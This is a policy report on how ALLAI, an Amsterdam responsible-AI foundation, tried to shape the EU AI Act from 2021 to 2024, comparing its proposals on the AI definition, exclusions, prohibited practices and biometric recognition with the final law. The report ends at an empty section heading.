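# ALLAI and the EU AI Act: what it asked for, 2021–2024, and what the law adopted

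## ALLAI, the draft law and the dispute over what it should cover

ALLAI is a small foundation in Amsterdam that promotes what it calls responsible AI. Between 2021 and 2024 it tried to change the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It published analyses of the European Commission's draft, proposed alternative wording and argued its case before the European Parliament and national parliaments. Some of what it asked for is now law, but that alone is weak evidence of influence, because governments, members of Parliament and other organisations were pressing for many of the same changes.

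ALLAI's founders are Catelijne Muller, a lawyer and its president, and the professors Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe. All three sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in 2018 to advise it. According to *AIA Q&A* (Muller and Schöppl, 2022), Dignum and van Wynsberghe were co-rapporteurs of the group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and Muller helped lead work on two other documents, on policy and on self-assessment. The non-binding guidelines set seven requirements. People should keep control of an AI system, and somebody should be accountable for its results. The system itself should be safe and reliable, protect privacy and handle data properly, be open about how it works, treat people fairly, and take account of its effects on society and the environment. The Commission later drew on the guidelines for its draft law, so ALLAI was commenting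 on a text based partly on its founders' work.

### From the draft to the law

The Commission published the draft, which ALLAI's papers call "the AIA", on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI by risk. It prohibited a short list of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. A provider (the developer who puts a system on the market) could sell a high-risk system only after meeting set requirements. A system was high-risk either because of the product it belonged to or because its use was named in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. A third group, including chatbots and deepfakes, carried only transparency duties. Everything else was free of new obligations, and data.europa.eu's *European Parliament and the Council reach ground-breaking agreement* puts most AI systems in that group.

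The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then had to agree on the text. The Council adopted its negotiating position, called the general approach, on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Closed negotiations between the two and the Commission, known as the trilogue, produced a deal in December 2023. The Act's preamble, as published by SpringLex (2024), dates Parliament's vote to 13 March 2024 and the Council's decision to 21 May 2024. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties phased in over several years.

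The European Union has already amended the AI Act once. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### How ALLAI intervened

On the day of the proposal, ALLAI welcomed the draft in a press release, *EU's AI Regulation* (2021), and reported that it included most of ALLAI's earlier recommendations "in one way or another". ALLAI also warned of numerous "backdoors", exceptions and caveats. That summer, Muller and Dignum went through the text in *Draft AI Act* and offered replacement wording to give policymakers "something to work with".

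ALLAI followed with a longer series in 2022, which its *AIA in-depth* summarises. The papers covered the law's objective, scope and definition, then the prohibited practices, then the classification of high-risk AI and the requirements for it. In March 2023 ALLAI published an analysis of the Council's general approach. As the negotiations continued, it published shorter briefs on biometric recognition (31 March 2023), general-purpose AI (4 May), an extra test for high-risk classification (17 July), open source (24 September) and the fundamental rights impact assessment (16 October). The dates of the briefs come from ALLAI's list of posts.

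Muller also spoke to lawmakers directly. On 21 March 2022 she appeared at a public hearing of the two parliamentary committees responsible for the draft law, on a panel with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* reports that she listed the exclusions already in the draft and those being proposed. On 26 September that year she gave evidence to the German Bundestag, for which she and her colleague Noah Schöppl had answered 18 written questions.

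Official records show little of this work. The EU Transparency Register is a public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. LobbyFacts' *Stichting ALLAI Nederland*, which republishes the register's data, shows that ALLAI joined on 20 October 2020, declared no lobbying costs and was no longer registered as of 13 May 2022, before any of the 2023 briefs. LobbyFacts lists one high-level meeting with the Commission, on 22 June 2020 with Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager, ten months before the draft appeared. Its list excludes meetings with lower-ranking Commission staff and members of Parliament.

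In its statement on the finished law, *AI Act approved* (2024), ALLAI says it played "a significant role" in advising Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, and several of the members who followed it for other political groups. It lists biometric recognition, general-purpose AI and high-risk systems as subjects of that advice, but not the definition of AI or the law's exclusions, on which it had campaigned since the first day. No published log of these conversations has come to light, so the claim rests on ALLAI's word.

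When the negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, ALLAI's *EU lawmakers reach deal on AI Act* called it historic but did not assess its contents. ALLAI's statement of May 2024 was favourable. In it, Muller welcomed the law's "hybrid nature", meaning that it protects fundamental rights through the detailed rules of a product regulation. She credited ALLAI with "quite a number of valuable contributions to the final text", but the statement does not identify them or list the requests that failed. Its reservation is general. It says that the law came out of "fierce negotiations and intense lobbying", and that organisations should keep asking "question zero", whether they want to use AI for a given purpose at all.

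### Muller's second role, and ALLAI's business

During the same months, Muller was also preparing an opinion on the draft as rapporteur for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and civil-society groups. Parliament and the Council consulted the EESC on the draft in June 2021. The committee adopted the opinion, *KI-Verordnung* (2021), on 22 September 2021 by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions.

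The opinion clearly overlaps with ALLAI's papers. Both state that existing laws already apply to AI, and both list the same five requirements of the Ethics Guidelines as missing from the draft. Both also invoke "human-in-command", Muller's principle that people decide whether and how to use AI and keep certain decisions for themselves. ALLAI's headline, *EESC approves Catelijne Muller's opinion on the AI Act with overwhelming majority*, attributes the opinion to her. The opinion is nevertheless the committee's position, and it carries weight because 225 members voted for it, most of whom had nothing to do with ALLAI. It did not bind the lawmakers. The Act's preamble cites it, but EU laws routinely cite the opinions of bodies that the lawmakers had to consult, so the citation does not show that they agreed with it.

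ALLAI also has a commercial stake in the Act. ALLAI's *Advocating Responsible AI Policies Worldwide* offers masterclasses on the law and a governance and compliance programme, and it tells prospective customers that ALLAI's close involvement in the Act means they will "learn from the best". ALLAI has given sessions to the Dutch tax authorities, the Dutch banking and insurance associations and a Swedish trade union confederation, among others. A broad law with many duties creates demand for such services, but it also burdens some of the customers, and Muller had been arguing for human-centred rules since the EESC's first opinion on AI in 2017, before ALLAI existed. ALLAI's statements about its own influence double as advertising, so the business is probably a better reason to be careful with those statements than to discount its legal arguments.

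### What counts as AI

The Act imposes no duties for a system outside its definition of AI, however much harm the system does. The draft defined an AI system as software that could, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that was developed using techniques listed in Annex I. The list had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply rules written by people; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. BSI's *Definition of AI (Art.3)* describes naming specific techniques as the more straightforward approach, given that nobody agrees on what intelligence is. A company could compare its methods with the list, and the Commission could update the list without a new law.

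Dignum objected on the day the draft came out. She pointed out in ALLAI's press release that some AI is "fully transparent, deterministic and explainable, but still invasive", and she wanted the law to focus on a system's properties and effects. The technique is a poor guide to harm, since a benefits office can wrongly flag families as fraudsters using either a simple scoring formula or a neural network. Muller and Schöppl later added that developers could get around a definition based on technique by switching to a method not on the list. The EESC noted that AI scientists did not regard some of the listed techniques as AI and thought the list left out other important ones.

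The draft already contained a remedy. *What is AI*, an article in the Swiss law journal Jusletter IT, quotes recital 6 of the draft's explanatory preamble, under which the definition should be based on "the key functional characteristics of the software". The EESC proposed deleting Annex I and slightly amending Article 3. It would define an AI system as software that can automatically generate such outputs for a set of human-defined objectives and so influence the environment it interacts with. This is nearly the Commission's wording, but it drops the clause about techniques and adds a word for automation.

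That wording sets no lower limit on what counts as AI. A payroll program arguably qualifies, because it automatically produces results that people act on. The EESC could reply that the heavy duties attach only to high-risk uses, so calling a payroll program AI would have little effect. Governments were not persuaded, and the Council narrowed the definition to systems developed through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to separate AI from simpler software (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*).

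In her September 2022 evidence, Muller called the latest proposal from the Czech government, which was chairing the Council's talks, "an important improvement" because it no longer referred to Annex I and relied on a system's properties instead. The position the Council adopted in December also omitted the annex but still listed two families of techniques.

The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and humans no longer have to define them.

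| Text | What counts as AI | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | Software that generates outputs for human-defined objectives | At least one from Annex I |
| EESC opinion, September 2021 | Software that does so automatically | None named |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Systems developed through two families of techniques | Machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
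| AI Act, 2024 | Machine-based systems that infer from input how to generate outputs | None named in Article 3(1) |

The Act drops the list and defines AI by its properties, as ALLAI wanted. It covers less than the EESC's wording would have, because it requires a system to infer, which a program that only carries out fixed instructions does not do. Article 3(1) follows almost word for word the definition that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in November 2023. Muller belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts, so ALLAI could conceivably have influenced the Act's wording indirectly, but nothing on record documents this.

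Techniques have also returned to the interpretation of the definition through the word "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warns against applying the definition mechanically and asks for an assessment of each system's characteristics, which is close to Dignum's position. But the guidelines explain inference by technique. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that these techniques include several kinds of machine learning and early expert systems for medical diagnosis, and considers it unclear why such expert systems count when the guidelines exclude other simple systems. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning.

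### The exclusions

ALLAI objected to several exemptions, which would put whole fields outside the law regardless of its definition of AI. Its analysis of the Council's position groups three of them as "blanket exclusions": military, defence and national security; research and development; and cooperation with the authorities of non-EU countries and with international organisations.

The draft had exempted only AI for exclusively military purposes, and the Council added defence and national security. Muller and Schöppl argued against the wider exemption before the Bundestag, whose members had asked about the German government's wish for separate rules for security agencies. They wrote that national security has no agreed definition, so the limits of the exemption would be uncertain. They also disputed its legal basis. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but the AI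 Act regulates products and not national security as such. EU rules on chemicals and motor vehicles apply without such an exemption, even though armies and intelligence services use both.

The governments prevailed. Article 2(3), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), exempts AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity carries out the activity. The exemption can therefore apply to a private contractor as well as a ministry. Because of the word "exclusively", the law still covers a system that the police also use for ordinary crime. On this point, the final text is further from ALLAI's position than the draft was.

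ALLAI did not ask for the law to cover research in full, but it worried that AI "does not tend to 'stay' in the lab". Researchers publish code on open platforms, anyone can then use it to build a high-risk system, and in most cases the only check before that system reaches the public is the builder's own assessment. Muller and Schöppl proposed following REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research and makes special arrangements for it. Lawmakers chose an exemption instead. According to the European Commission, research, development and prototyping before a system's release fall outside the Act. Testing in real-world conditions is subject to separate rules, which require a testing plan and, generally, the informed consent of the people involved. These rules resemble what ALLAI had in mind, but they protect test subjects and do not address published code.

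From the start, the draft exempted public authorities of non-EU countries and international organisations that use AI under agreements with the EU or its member states on police and judicial cooperation. Lawmakers kept the exemption in Article 2(4) but added the condition that the country or organisation must provide adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights. ALLAI had wanted the exclusions reconsidered, so this condition was a modest gain for it.

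Muller and Schöppl also criticised the draft for leaving the requirements for high-risk AI in aviation, cars, shipping and railways to later sectoral rules, although it applied them directly to toys, lifts and medical devices. They feared that airport surveillance and even hiring in the aviation sector would escape the requirements. That reading looks too broad, because the draft exempted only high-risk systems that were themselves products under the sectoral laws, or safety components of such products. An airline's recruitment software is neither. The final Article 2(2) keeps the special treatment but limits it to product-related systems, so uses listed in Annex III remain covered in these industries too.

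The boundary came up again in 2026. In an open letter, *AI Act should keep its horizontal scope*, ALLAI and seven other organisations opposed a proposal to move more product groups into the lightly covered category. The amending regulation of that July lets the Commission limit individual requirements for products that remain directly covered, where sectoral law already protects people equally well.

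### Systems already in use

Muller and Dignum also wanted the law to cover "legacy AI", meaning systems on the market or in use before the rules apply. The draft covered such high-risk systems only if their design or purpose later changed significantly. The EESC made the same request as ALLAI and also asked for the law to cover the AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas and asylum, which the draft largely exempted. Muller and Schöppl explained that those databases mattered because AI at the border mainly affects vulnerable people such as asylum seekers.

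Lawmakers spared older systems to provide legal certainty, give companies time to adapt, and ensure continuity for those who depend on the systems, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Otherwise, a hospital or bank that bought a lawful product would have to replace it or have it reassessed. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* calls the result a temporal loophole and notes that general product safety rules do not let non-compliant goods stay on sale in this way.

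Article 111 of the final law, in the original version set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, applies the Act to high-risk systems in place before 2 August 2026 only after a significant change in their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The large EU databases also lost their general exemption, and their older AI components must comply by the end of 2030. ALLAI and the EESC therefore got much of what they wanted for public-sector systems, though with a long delay, and very little for those of private companies. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to old and new systems alike.

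The 2026 amendment enlarged the private exemption, because delaying the high-risk duties also delayed the cut-off for older systems. The annotated text in *Article 111* gives the new cut-off dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An employer can now put a hiring system into service in November 2027 and keep using it for years outside the high-risk rules, provided its design does not change significantly.

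## Bans on manipulation, social scoring and certain machine decisions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems for certain practices in the EU. Uses listed in Annex III remain lawful, so the choice of list mattered, and ALLAI wanted Article 5 to ban more practices.

In 2021 ALLAI praised the Commission's courage in prohibiting some uses of AI, but Muller worried about "loopholes" in the wording. The EESC agreed that the listed practices had no social benefit, but thought unclear drafting would make some of the prohibitions easy to evade.

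### Manipulation

The draft had two bans on manipulation. The first, which Boucher quotes on a personal website, covered AI systems that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The second covered systems that distorted behaviour by exploiting a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, with the same actual or likely harms.

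Few real products would meet all of these conditions, and ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2* called the practices covered "very rare and narrow". A subliminal message is one people cannot consciously notice, such as an image flashed for a fraction of a second. Online, people usually see the advert or recommended video that influences them, but not the profile that led a system to choose it. The EESC similarly noted that AI often selects the audience rather than supplying the subliminal technique.

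The harm condition excluded many more cases. Muller, Christofer Talvitie and Schöppl argued in Verfassungsblog's *Our Minds, Monitored and Manipulated* (2022) that AI damages elections and public debate gradually, so nobody can trace the damage to a single event. They cited Cambridge Analytica, which exploited the data of 87 million Facebook users to build profiles for political gain. Suppose a party uses such profiles to send frightening adverts to anxious voters. The adverts are visible and probably injure nobody, so the draft would have allowed them even if they decided the election. According to the article, the Commission intended the prohibitions to be narrow and to address only the most severe harm.

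The EESC proposed wording that dropped the condition about technique and widened the list of harms. It wanted the same harms added to the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

| | Commission draft, 2021 | EESC opinion, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Any | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Intent | Required | Required | Not required; the effect is enough |
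| Harm | Physical or psychological | To fundamental rights, health, safety, democracy or the rule of law | Significant harm to a person or group |

The EESC's wording could ban too much. An algorithm that shows beer adverts to likely drinkers is meant to change their behaviour and may harm their health, but few people would call that manipulation. Harm to democracy is also hard to judge in individual cases, because every successful political campaign changes votes and its opponents may sincerely believe the result is harmful.

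The Council kept "subliminal" but removed the need to prove intent. Parliament's version, set out in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), added manipulative and deceptive techniques but required the harm to be significant. Article 5(1)(a) combines these changes. It can cover a chatbot that talks people into a fraudulent investment, even though they can read every word, because the technique may be deceptive and the harm may be financial.

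Political micro-targeting, the case that most concerned ALLAI, is still mostly outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives automated profiling for political targeting as its example of a practice that could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. The Commission's guidelines move closer to ALLAI's position by extending the ban to techniques that shape people's opinions and suggesting that it could apply to unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest. But the ban still requires harm to a person or group, and Article 5(1)(a) does not mention harm to democracy or the rule of law.

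Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities, now also protects people in a difficult social or economic situation. In one of the Commission's examples, an algorithm targets residents of poor postcodes with adverts for predatory financial products. This addition was already in the Council's general approach of December 2022, although the Future of Privacy Forum credits Parliament with it.

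Muller and Schöppl proposed a further ban, on the indiscriminate tracking and profiling of people's lives. They conceded that prohibiting it "might be challenging" but wanted lawmakers at least to curb it. Their position makes most sense if a ban deters companies even when regulators can rarely enforce it.

A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company has good reason to have its lawyers check a product before release. Regulators could not impose these fines until August 2025, but according to a Dutch paper on Privacy-Web, victims might have been able to sue before then.

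To be deterred, a company must also be able to tell what is illegal and expect that somebody could prove a violation. EU Law Analysis (2025) considers manipulation difficult to define in its discussion of chatbots that win their users' trust. A regulator must show that the system used a forbidden technique, that the technique changed people's behaviour and that the change caused significant harm or was likely to. Much of the evidence for this is on the company's servers.

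The ban therefore probably deters flagrant products, such as a toy that dares children to do dangerous things, much better than it deters personalised feeds and adverts, which a company can defend as ordinary persuasion. In December 2024, *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (Shrishak, 2024) was still asking the Commission to treat behavioural advertising as prohibited manipulation. Muller, Talvitie and Schöppl did not expect a ban to be enough. They wanted platforms not to track or target people by default, which would be easier to enforce because a regulator can check a default setting without having to prove that a platform affected anyone's thinking.

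### Social scoring

The draft prohibited public authorities, and anyone acting for them, from using AI to rate people's trustworthiness on the basis of their social behaviour or personality. The ban applied only if the score led to people being treated badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that was unjustified or disproportionate to what they had done.

ALLAI thought this was too narrow, because companies score people too. Like the EESC, it wanted the ban to cover private actors. Muller and Schöppl acknowledged that Europe had no general citizen scores of the kind they associated with China, but pointed to scores for single purposes, such as detecting benefits fraud or deciding who gets a mortgage. The EESC feared that without a wider ban, scoring would spread to areas such as the workplace.

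Muller and Dignum also wanted a clearer line between social scoring and acceptable evaluation. They proposed that an evaluation should count as social scoring when it uses information that is "not reasonably relevant for, related to or proportionate to the assessment". For example, a driving record is relevant to the price of car insurance, but a record of late library books is not.

The Council extended the ban on social scoring to private actors in 2022. Parliament's negotiators did the same in a compromise text of February 2023, according to European Business Review's *AI Act* (2023). This gave ALLAI and the EESC what they had asked for. When negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, EESC's *AI Act* listed a ban on social scoring "irrespective of who performs it" among the committee's recommendations that had become law.

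Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grady (2023) argued in *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector* that the extension would hurt consumers. Companies already use scores to assess creditworthiness, evaluate employees and remove hateful content. Ratings help passengers choose drivers and gig workers find clients. Grady added that EU law, especially the Digital Services Act, already covers such profiling, and that customers who dislike a company's scoring can go elsewhere.

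The ban would not cover most of these examples. A driver's rating comes from passengers and affects the driver's work with passengers, so it is used in the same context it came from. The Digital Services Act regulates online services and has little to do with how a bank or landlord chooses customers. People also cannot easily go elsewhere if they do not know that a score counted against them, or if every lender buys the same score.

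Grady's objection is more persuasive for companies that deliberately use information from another context. The streaming platform Twitch bans users for offences committed offline, and Match Group, which owns Tinder, excludes people from all its dating services for behaviour unrelated to dating. A record of violence is surely relevant to a dating service, so ALLAI's line would probably allow the service to exclude someone for it. It is less clear that the Act's condition about unrelated contexts would allow this, although a ban for one serious offence may not count as a social score.

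A mortgage application shows how the tests differ. Suppose a private bank's software scores an applicant's reliability from two years of social-media activity, including who their friends are and how late at night they post. The applicant's income and debts meet the bank's usual standards, but the bank refuses the loan because the score is low.

The draft would not have prohibited this, because the bank is not a public authority. It would have classed the software as a high-risk system for assessing creditworthiness, which the bank could have used if it met the requirements.

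ALLAI's test would probably make the practice illegal, since friendships and bedtimes seem irrelevant to a mortgage. The bank might reply that, in its data, people who post at 3 a.m. miss more payments. If "relevant" means only that the information helps predict the outcome, a company with enough data could justify almost anything. The test therefore depends heavily on the word "reasonably" and on proportionality. Searching through two years of someone's social life for a slightly better forecast is arguably disproportionate.

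The bank would probably lose under Article 5(1)(c) too. It evaluated the applicant's social behaviour over a period of time, and the score led to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the posts. The bank could argue that recital 31 of the Act (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) leaves room for lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose, and that the Commission does not regard credit scoring as prohibited in itself, as RiskTemplate (2026) reports. But the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) protect credit scoring that uses relevant financial information, and their examples of illegal scoring include a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide on housing loans.

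The Commission's guidelines bring the law close to ALLAI's definition of social scoring, but they still differ. If the applicant had posted about losing a job, the post would be relevant to the loan even though it came from a different context. ALLAI's definition might let the bank use it, while a literal reading of the Act might not. Lawmakers extended the ban to new actors but largely kept the draft's two conditions instead of adopting ALLAI's definition. Much of the clarity ALLAI wanted comes only from the guidelines, which are not binding.

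Whether to ban AI systems used in public benefits or treat them as high-risk remained disputed. Human Rights Watch (2023) warned during the final negotiations that the proposals treated most systems for allocating benefits as high-risk, although many were social scoring systems that used a wide range of personal data to flag people as possible fraudsters. ALLAI's requests varied. *AIA in-depth #3a* asked lawmakers to add the prediction of benefits fraud to the high-risk list, but Muller and Schöppl told the Bundestag that it should be prohibited. The final law treats AI that assesses eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, unless the system also meets the conditions for social scoring, which is banned.

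### Predictive policing

The draft classified AI that estimates a person's risk of committing a crime as high-risk. ALLAI wanted predictive policing and criminal profiling banned altogether in policing, criminal justice, asylum, migration and border control.

The EESC objected that such predictions typically rely on features that a person shares with people in earlier cases, such as address, income, nationality, debts or the behaviour of relatives. A person who matches a convicted offender then becomes a suspect, although nothing connects that person with a crime. The committee regarded this as a threat to the presumption of innocence.

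The Council did not want a ban. In September 2022 its Czech presidency proposed taking crime analytics off the high-risk list, and Muller and Schöppl objected. Parliament voted in June 2023 for a broad ban that covered predictions about individuals and groups, and both administrative and criminal offences.

The final Article 5(1)(d) is much narrower. It bans predicting whether a person will commit a criminal offence only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics, a limit the Future of Privacy Forum stresses. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

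The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling. It applies if police software labels a man a future burglar because of his neighbourhood, debts and friends. If the software also gives real weight to a witness statement that places him near a burglary, the system is high-risk rather than banned, even if the profile still dominates the result. Police may use software to forecast which streets will see the most burglaries, since that is not a prediction about an individual. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines exclude predictions of administrative offences from the ban, which can include benefits fraud, depending on national law.

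ALLAI won recognition that some predictive policing is unacceptable, but the law prohibits only its crudest form. This limit is partly reasonable, because police and courts have long assessed individual risk, for example when deciding on parole, and a total ban would deprive them of tools that might outperform an officer's hunch. But the EESC's objection applies to any system that counts characteristics a person shares with others as grounds for suspicion, even if it also considers a little other evidence.

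### Decisions reserved for people

ALLAI's most ambitious request followed from Muller's human-in-command principle, under which people may refuse to hand a decision to a machine, however well the machine would make it. This goes further than human oversight, in which a person supervises a system that somebody has already decided to use.

Muller and Schöppl thought the draft assumed that a system meeting the requirements for high-risk AI could largely replace human judgement in hiring, policing or the courts. They wanted certain decisions reserved for people because most AI was technically incapable of making them at a human level, and because it was questionable whether machines should make them at all. The first reason weakens as AI improves. The second is moral, and the EESC's *AI in Europe* quotes Muller's version of it, that "not all decisions can be reduced to ones and zeros" because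 many have a moral component and serious consequences.

In its paper on high-risk classification, ALLAI asked for Article 5 to prohibit certain AI-driven employment decisions, such as hiring and dismissal, as well as AI that makes judicial decisions or counts votes in elections. Neither the Council nor Parliament adopted any of these bans.

The law allows AI in hiring and dismissal but classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that analyses and ranks applicants, which shows why ALLAI's ban would have been difficult to apply. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the first 20 applications, a person formally makes the choice, but the software has in effect rejected 480 people. A ban on fully automated decisions would not cover this case, and one broad enough to cover it, applying to all AI-driven decisions, would also outlaw much of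 the screening software employers use to handle large numbers of applications.

Muller and Schöppl knew of the difficulty from data-protection law. The right to human intervention there exists only for fully automated decisions, and it has led to many court cases about what counts as meaningful intervention. The high-risk category avoids part of the problem because, according to Open Legal Blog Archive (2026), the Commission's classification guidance states that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the category.

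The law comes closer to ALLAI's position on court judgments. It treats AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, and recital 61, reproduced by DATUREX, adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". This is the human-in-command principle, though the recital does not use that name. But a recital only helps to interpret the law and does not itself create a prohibition. The European Commission also classes software that drafts whole judgments, including the reasoning and the decision, as high-risk. A judge may therefore sign a ruling that a machine wrote, and the recital offers little protection if the judge barely reads the ruling.

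Vote counting appears to fall outside both lists. The elections entry in Annex III, as published by SpringLex, covers AI intended to influence the outcome of a vote or the way people vote, and does not mention counting. A counting system is hardly intended to influence the outcome, even if a faulty one could. Of ALLAI's requests, this one also fits its argument least well, because counting votes takes accuracy rather than moral judgement. A better reason to leave counting to people is that ordinary citizens can watch a hand count and check it.

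## Biometric and emotion recognition

ALLAI's broadest proposal for Article 5 was a general ban on biometric recognition, its term for AI that uses people's bodies or behaviour to work out who they are, which group they belong to or what they feel. Such systems can analyse a face, a fingerprint, a heartbeat or the way someone walks or types. The Commission's draft prohibited only one police use of them.

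### Four purposes

Muller (2023), in *Biometric Recognition*, divided the technology by purpose. Verification compares a person with their own stored data (one-to-one), as when a phone checks its owner's fingerprint. Identification compares a person with many records in a database (one-to-many), as when police check a face from a station camera against a list of wanted people. Categorisation assigns a person to a group. Muller's example is a display that chooses adverts by the viewer's age or gender. Assessment is supposed to detect a person's traits, emotions or intentions, as when interview software rates an applicant's enthusiasm from facial movements and tone of voice.

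Categorisation and assessment work on complete strangers, because the system does not need a name. A ban on identification therefore leaves both untouched.

The final law defines verification, identification, categorisation and emotion recognition separately, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions. According to Bird & Bird's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*, the draft already defined the last two, and Parliament added the others in its 2023 position. These categories resemble Muller's list, but EU privacy regulators had used most of them since 2012, so lawmakers did not need ALLAI to supply them.

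### What the draft left lawful

The draft prohibited "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. A use was illegal only if it met every part of that description:

- It had to be identification. Police could run a live camera that judged whether passengers looked nervous, because that is assessment.
- It had to happen in real time. Police could record the same passengers and identify them the next day.
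- It had to be remote, which left out a scanner held close to someone's face.
- It had to take place in a publicly accessible space, so offices and factories were outside the ban.
- It had to serve law enforcement. A shop, stadium or employer could do what the police could not.

Even a use that met all five conditions for the ban was legal if its purpose was to search for victims of crime (including missing children), prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find people suspected of certain serious offences.

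Muller correctly concluded that the draft would still allow most biometric recognition, but companies were less free than this suggests. The draft classed remote identification as high-risk, and the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, already restricted the use of biometric data to identify people. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a practice that Article 5 of the AI Act does not prohibit can still be unlawful under the GDPR. A supermarket that wanted to recognise every customer would have needed a legal basis, such as explicit consent, which it could hardly get from everyone who walked in.

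### The argument for a general ban

Muller's argument began with privacy. She thought debates about AI focused too much on data, when constant watching, sorting and assessment also affect people's physical, psychological and moral integrity. On this view, an employer who films staff all day to judge their moods wrongs them even if the employer keeps the recordings secure and deletes them every evening.

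She then discussed what she called group anonymity. A person at a demonstration is normally anonymous among thousands of others, and people who expect the authorities to identify everyone present may stay at home. Because a demonstrator cannot know who will search the footage later, this argument applies to recordings as much as to live cameras, which makes the draft's real-time condition hard to defend.

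Muller also warned that a ban binding only public bodies would concentrate expertise, data and power in private companies, which were already dominant. This is a reason to treat companies and police alike, but that could equally mean allowing both to use the technology under strict rules, so the case for a ban depends on the first two points.

Muller also criticised the science behind emotion recognition, arguing that no sound evidence shows that a face, gait, heart rate or tone of voice reveals what a person feels, let alone what that person will do. According to a meta-study she cited, AI could at most recognise how one person interprets another's features. If people label thousands of photographs of scowling faces "angry", for instance, the software learns to predict that label. But a scowling applicant may be concentrating, and labellers from another culture may read the expression differently.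 In her view, claims that software can predict success in a job from tiny facial movements had no scientific basis.

Muller also objected that the technology is intrusive. Improvements in the technology could weaken the scientific argument against it but would strengthen this objection, because an employer who could read workers' feelings accurately would know things they have good reason to keep to themselves.

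She proposed reversing the draft's approach by banning biometric recognition in general and listing the uses that could continue. Verification, such as to unlock a device or a laboratory door, could remain legal as long as nobody could use it as a loophole. Emotion recognition could have exceptions where it offered a scientifically sound benefit.

Others had already asked for much of this. In June 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued *Joint Opinion 5/2021*. They called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", by companies as well as the police. They also wanted to ban sorting people biometrically by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of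 discrimination, and emotion recognition except for well-specified health or research purposes. In their press release, the heads of the EDPB and EDPS (2021) said that remote identification in public places meant "the end of anonymity in those places".

Three months later, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), with Muller as rapporteur, largely endorsed this call and extended it to spaces that are not open to the public, such as workplaces. It exempted authentication in specific cases, such as access to security-sensitive rooms. Muller's 2023 proposal also applied beyond public spaces. ALLAI and the EESC therefore wanted the ban on recognition of faces and other features to cover more physical spaces than the regulators did, but the regulators went further online, where they also wanted to prohibit large-scale remote identification.

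The EESC said that emotion recognition had no solid scientific basis, yet it would have allowed the technology for certain health purposes where recognising a patient's emotions matters. This is a weakness in its position, because doctors need accurate tools at least as much as employers do. Muller's version is more consistent because it requires a scientifically sound benefit for any exception.

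Others had made requests similar to ALLAI's before 2023. The European Economic and Social Committee called for a ban on biometric surveillance and emotion tracking in 2020, also with Muller as rapporteur, and the European consumer organisation BEUC asked for similar prohibitions in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021). Muller reported that several groups in Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition. Parliament's vote for broad biometric bans, eleven weeks after her brief, is therefore poor evidence that the brief changed anyone's mind.

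### The case for police exceptions

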